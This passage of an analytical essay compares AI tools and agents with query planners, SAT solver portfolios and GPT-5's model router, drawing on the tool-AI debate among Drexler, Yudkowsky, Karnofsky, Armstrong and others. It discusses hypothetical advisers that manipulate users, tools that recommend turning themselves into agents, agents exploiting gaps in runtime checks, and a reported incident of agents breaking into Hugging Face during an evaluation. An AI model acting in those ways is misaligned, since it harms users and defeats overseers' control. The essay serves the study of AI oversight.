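Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) makes the best-developed case for carrying the precedents over. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) presents it as an example of "bounded services", an approach in which developers get general competence from a collection of services that plan, forecast, check and summarize. People and institutions combine the services and keep the authority to act. A solver portfolio is a modest example of the same design, because it can handle a wide range of formulas without needing any one solver to be good at all of them.

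Boaz Barak, a computer scientist, has defended a related view in reply to Gwern. He accepts that people will build AI agents and doesn't insist on keeping humans in the loop. But he thinks training a very large model to make predictions from fixed data is hard to beat as a way of turning computation into intelligence. In a system like GPT-3.5, developers spent about 99.9% of the computation on a predictor with no agency, and the rest on an adapter that made it useful as a chatbot.

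If this is right, the most capable component of an AI system could be as passive as an index in a database. But a component's share of the computation is a poor guide to how much it controls the system. A query planner may run for only a few milliseconds and still determine how an hour-long job is carried out. A predictor can also produce agent-like behaviour. Gwern regarded the danger from planners inside tools as mostly theoretical until he saw how well GPT-3 could imitate agents, even though it was trained only to predict text.

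Services that only advise people have their own weaknesses. According to *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI*, they may still steer people through their recommendations, and people who rely on them may gradually stop checking the advice.

Yudkowsky's reply to Karnofsky concentrates on how hard it would be to specify a safe adviser. "Just make suggestions" is easy to say in English. A programmer would have to turn it into something like "choose the explanation that brings the user's beliefs closest to the truth", and then work out what a powerful search would do with that. Yudkowsky found four components in Karnofsky's sketch that nobody had explained how to build. A query planner has a simple version of nearly all of them:

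| What a general adviser needs | What a query planner has instead |
|---|---|
| An understanding of what the user wants | An exact request in SQL |
| A model of how actions affect the world | Table statistics and a cost formula |
| A way to find good plans without trying them all | Dynamic programming over join orders |
| A way to explain the plan to the user | Little need for one, because the user wants the rows |

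The precedents were safe partly because people had already done the difficult work of inventing a language in which a request has one correct answer, and rules that every plan must follow to return that answer. No such language or rules exist for a question like "How should I treat my disease?"

Yudkowsky relays a commenter's example in which a user asks an adviser for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The adviser reports that death is certain and close, because it has predicted that the user will respond by committing suicide, which removes the disease at no cost. The specification rewarded the predicted result but left out what the user obviously meant. A query planner couldn't make this mistake, because it makes no predictions about the user and isn't scored on changing the user's behaviour.

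He also argues that a very capable planner would need to invent new methods. Mathematicians took 15 years to prove that some positions of a Rubik's Cube need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to find a program that solves every position in 20 or fewer. They did this by studying the puzzle's structure and writing new code. A planner that outperformed people on such problems would need to do original computer science, whereas a database chooses among join methods people have already invented.

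Yudkowsky's objections establish that a general adviser could be dangerous and that calling it a tool wouldn't make it safe, but not that every powerful tool would be dangerous. They are much weaker when people can state a problem exactly and check the answer independently, as they can in SAT solving. The precedents are most relevant to AI tools for that kind of work.

Armstrong raises a different worry, that for many goals the best plan may be to turn the tool into an agent that pursues them. A tool that has to find the best plan using its owner's resources could consider this option because it is one of those resources. A commenter objected that a tool instructed to do a finite task and stop would not create such an agent. Armstrong replied that a tool told to suggest a plan and stop could still suggest turning itself into an agent.

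A query planner can't produce a plan for building a more powerful program, because its plans can contain only operations such as scans, joins and sorts. Text can describe almost any plan, including that one, so a language model that only answers questions still has an enormous range of options.

### Four systems side by side

The table compares two of the precedents with two kinds of AI system. A tool-using agent here means a language model connected to software that carries out its commands and returns the results.

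| | Query planner | Solver portfolio | Model router | Tool-using agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option set | Equivalent plans for one query | A fixed list of solvers | A few models or levels of effort | Any text, and any action its tools allow |
| Origin of the objective | A cost formula that people wrote | A score that people chose, with learned predictions | Training on user behaviour and correctness | Instructions, plus whatever training produced |
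| Knowledge of the outside world | Table statistics | Features of the formula | The conversation and patterns from earlier ones | Broad knowledge from text and tool results |
| Memory across runs | Statistics, but usually no record of its own mistakes | None after training, in SATzilla's case | Later training on new data | Whatever files or notes it can save |
| Access to its own limits | None | None | None that its developers have described | Depends on its permissions |

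The properties matter more in combination, and none of the precedents had more than one of them. SMAC could find a bug only by chance, but an agent with a wide set of options, knowledge of how tests and permissions work, and notes from earlier attempts could search for one systematically.

Tool-using agents share one important protection with databases. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* describes a boundary between the trained model and the ordinary software around it (the runtime). The runtime can control which tools the model may use, when it stops, how often it retries and what is kept in memory, much as a database can set a time limit on a query. The model can only send requests across the boundary as text or code.

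But the paper expects the boundary to weaken, as control keeps moving into the model unless people deliberately resist it. Developers increasingly train agents by rewarding the results of long sequences of tool use. The model then learns which tool to use, when to stop and how to recover from mistakes, leaving fewer decisions to the runtime. This makes agents more reliable, because they depend less on the exact wording of prompts and other details of the runtime. It also leaves fewer places where an outsider can see or change a decision, and a model trained under strong pressure for results may learn to exploit gaps in the runtime's checks.

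The precedents include nothing like the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation.

### Routers that choose a model

A model router is much closer to the precedents, because it does for language models roughly what SATzilla does for SAT solvers. Goldman (2025) explains in *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* that the idea is older than GPT-5, but that GPT-5 brought it to a very large number of people.

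OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 with a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for hard ones, and a router to choose between them. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card*, the router bases its choice on the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI keeps training the router on how often users switch models, which answers they prefer and measured correctness. When a user reaches a usage limit, smaller versions of the models take over.

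In an invented example of what a router can gain, 80 of every 100 requests are easy, and the fast model and the reasoning model both answer them correctly. The fast model gets 40% of the 20 hard requests right, and the reasoning model gets 90%. A fast answer takes 1 unit of compute and a reasoned one takes 10. The imperfect router in the table labels 15 of the 20 hard requests and 8 of the 80 easy ones as hard.

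| Method | Correct answers out of 100 | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Always use the fast model | 88 | 1 |
| Always use the reasoning model | 98 | 10 |
| Perfect router | 98 | 2.8 |
| Imperfect router | 95.5 | 3.07 |

Even the imperfect router gets three quarters of the possible improvement with less than a third of the computation that always reasoning would use. If it breaks and sends everything to the fast model, the overall score falls by only 7.5 answers, but the number of correct answers on the hard requests falls from 15.5 out of 20 to 8.

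Something like this seems to have happened when GPT-5 launched. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in a post reproduced by Willison (2025) that the "autoswitcher" had been down for part of the previous day, which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". He said OpenAI was also changing when the router switched models. In one test reported by The Edge Singapore, GPT-5 counted three b's in "blueberry" and got the right answer only when told to "think harder".

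A router's options, unlike a query planner's, can give different answers. So even a router that works as designed can fail the first test for a benign optimizer, which is that it leaves the answer unchanged.

The router's training signals are also less reliable than measured running time. In the example, the fast model gets 12 of the 20 hard requests wrong. If users notice only half of each model's errors and their reactions are the only signal, the fast model appears to have answered 14 correctly instead of 8, and the reasoning model 19 instead of 18. The reasoning model's advantage then appears to be 5 answers instead of 10, and a router trained on these reactions would use it too rarely. Measuring correctness can fix this where somebody knows the right answer, but in an ordinary conversation often nobody does.

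Users couldn't easily tell what the router was optimizing. *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* notes that OpenAI had not disclosed the router's architecture. Some users suspected that the router steered expensive requests to cheaper models, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast and Thinking modes*. OpenAI responded to the criticism by letting people choose a mode and showing which model had written an answer.

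In September 2025 OpenAI began testing another use of routing. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that the system might switch models in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation. It chose a model separately for each message. The aim was to handle the conversation with more care, so a mistake could matter in ways that cost and speed don't measure.

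That December, OpenAI removed automatic switching to reasoning for free users and subscribers to its cheapest plan, and made the fast GPT-5.2 Instant their default. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* quotes the release note of 11 December. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, which draws on reporting by WIRED, reports that the router had raised the use of reasoning models from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers, but had hurt the number of people using ChatGPT each day.

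Earlier suspicions that the router saved OpenAI money are consistent with this. A router costs less than sending every request to a reasoning model but more than sending every request to a fast one, so whether it saves money depends on which model people would have used without it.

The later changes resemble what administrators do with query planners. In March 2026 OpenAI moved automatic switching for paying users into a "Configure" menu, according to Devicebase's *Updates to the model picker in ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu models limits* says that an organization's administrator can make the router use a smaller reasoning model than it otherwise would. By September, OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* said that the voice version could use a stronger model to search or to reason through harder questions, and that the user chose the model and the amount of reasoning.

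So far this fits the precedents well. The router made some answers worse, used more computation than OpenAI wanted and annoyed people, and OpenAI could switch it off for a large group of users. But OpenAI wrote in the system card that it planned to combine the fast and reasoning abilities in a single model. Such a model could control how long it works on a request, and an administrator would have no separate router to redirect.
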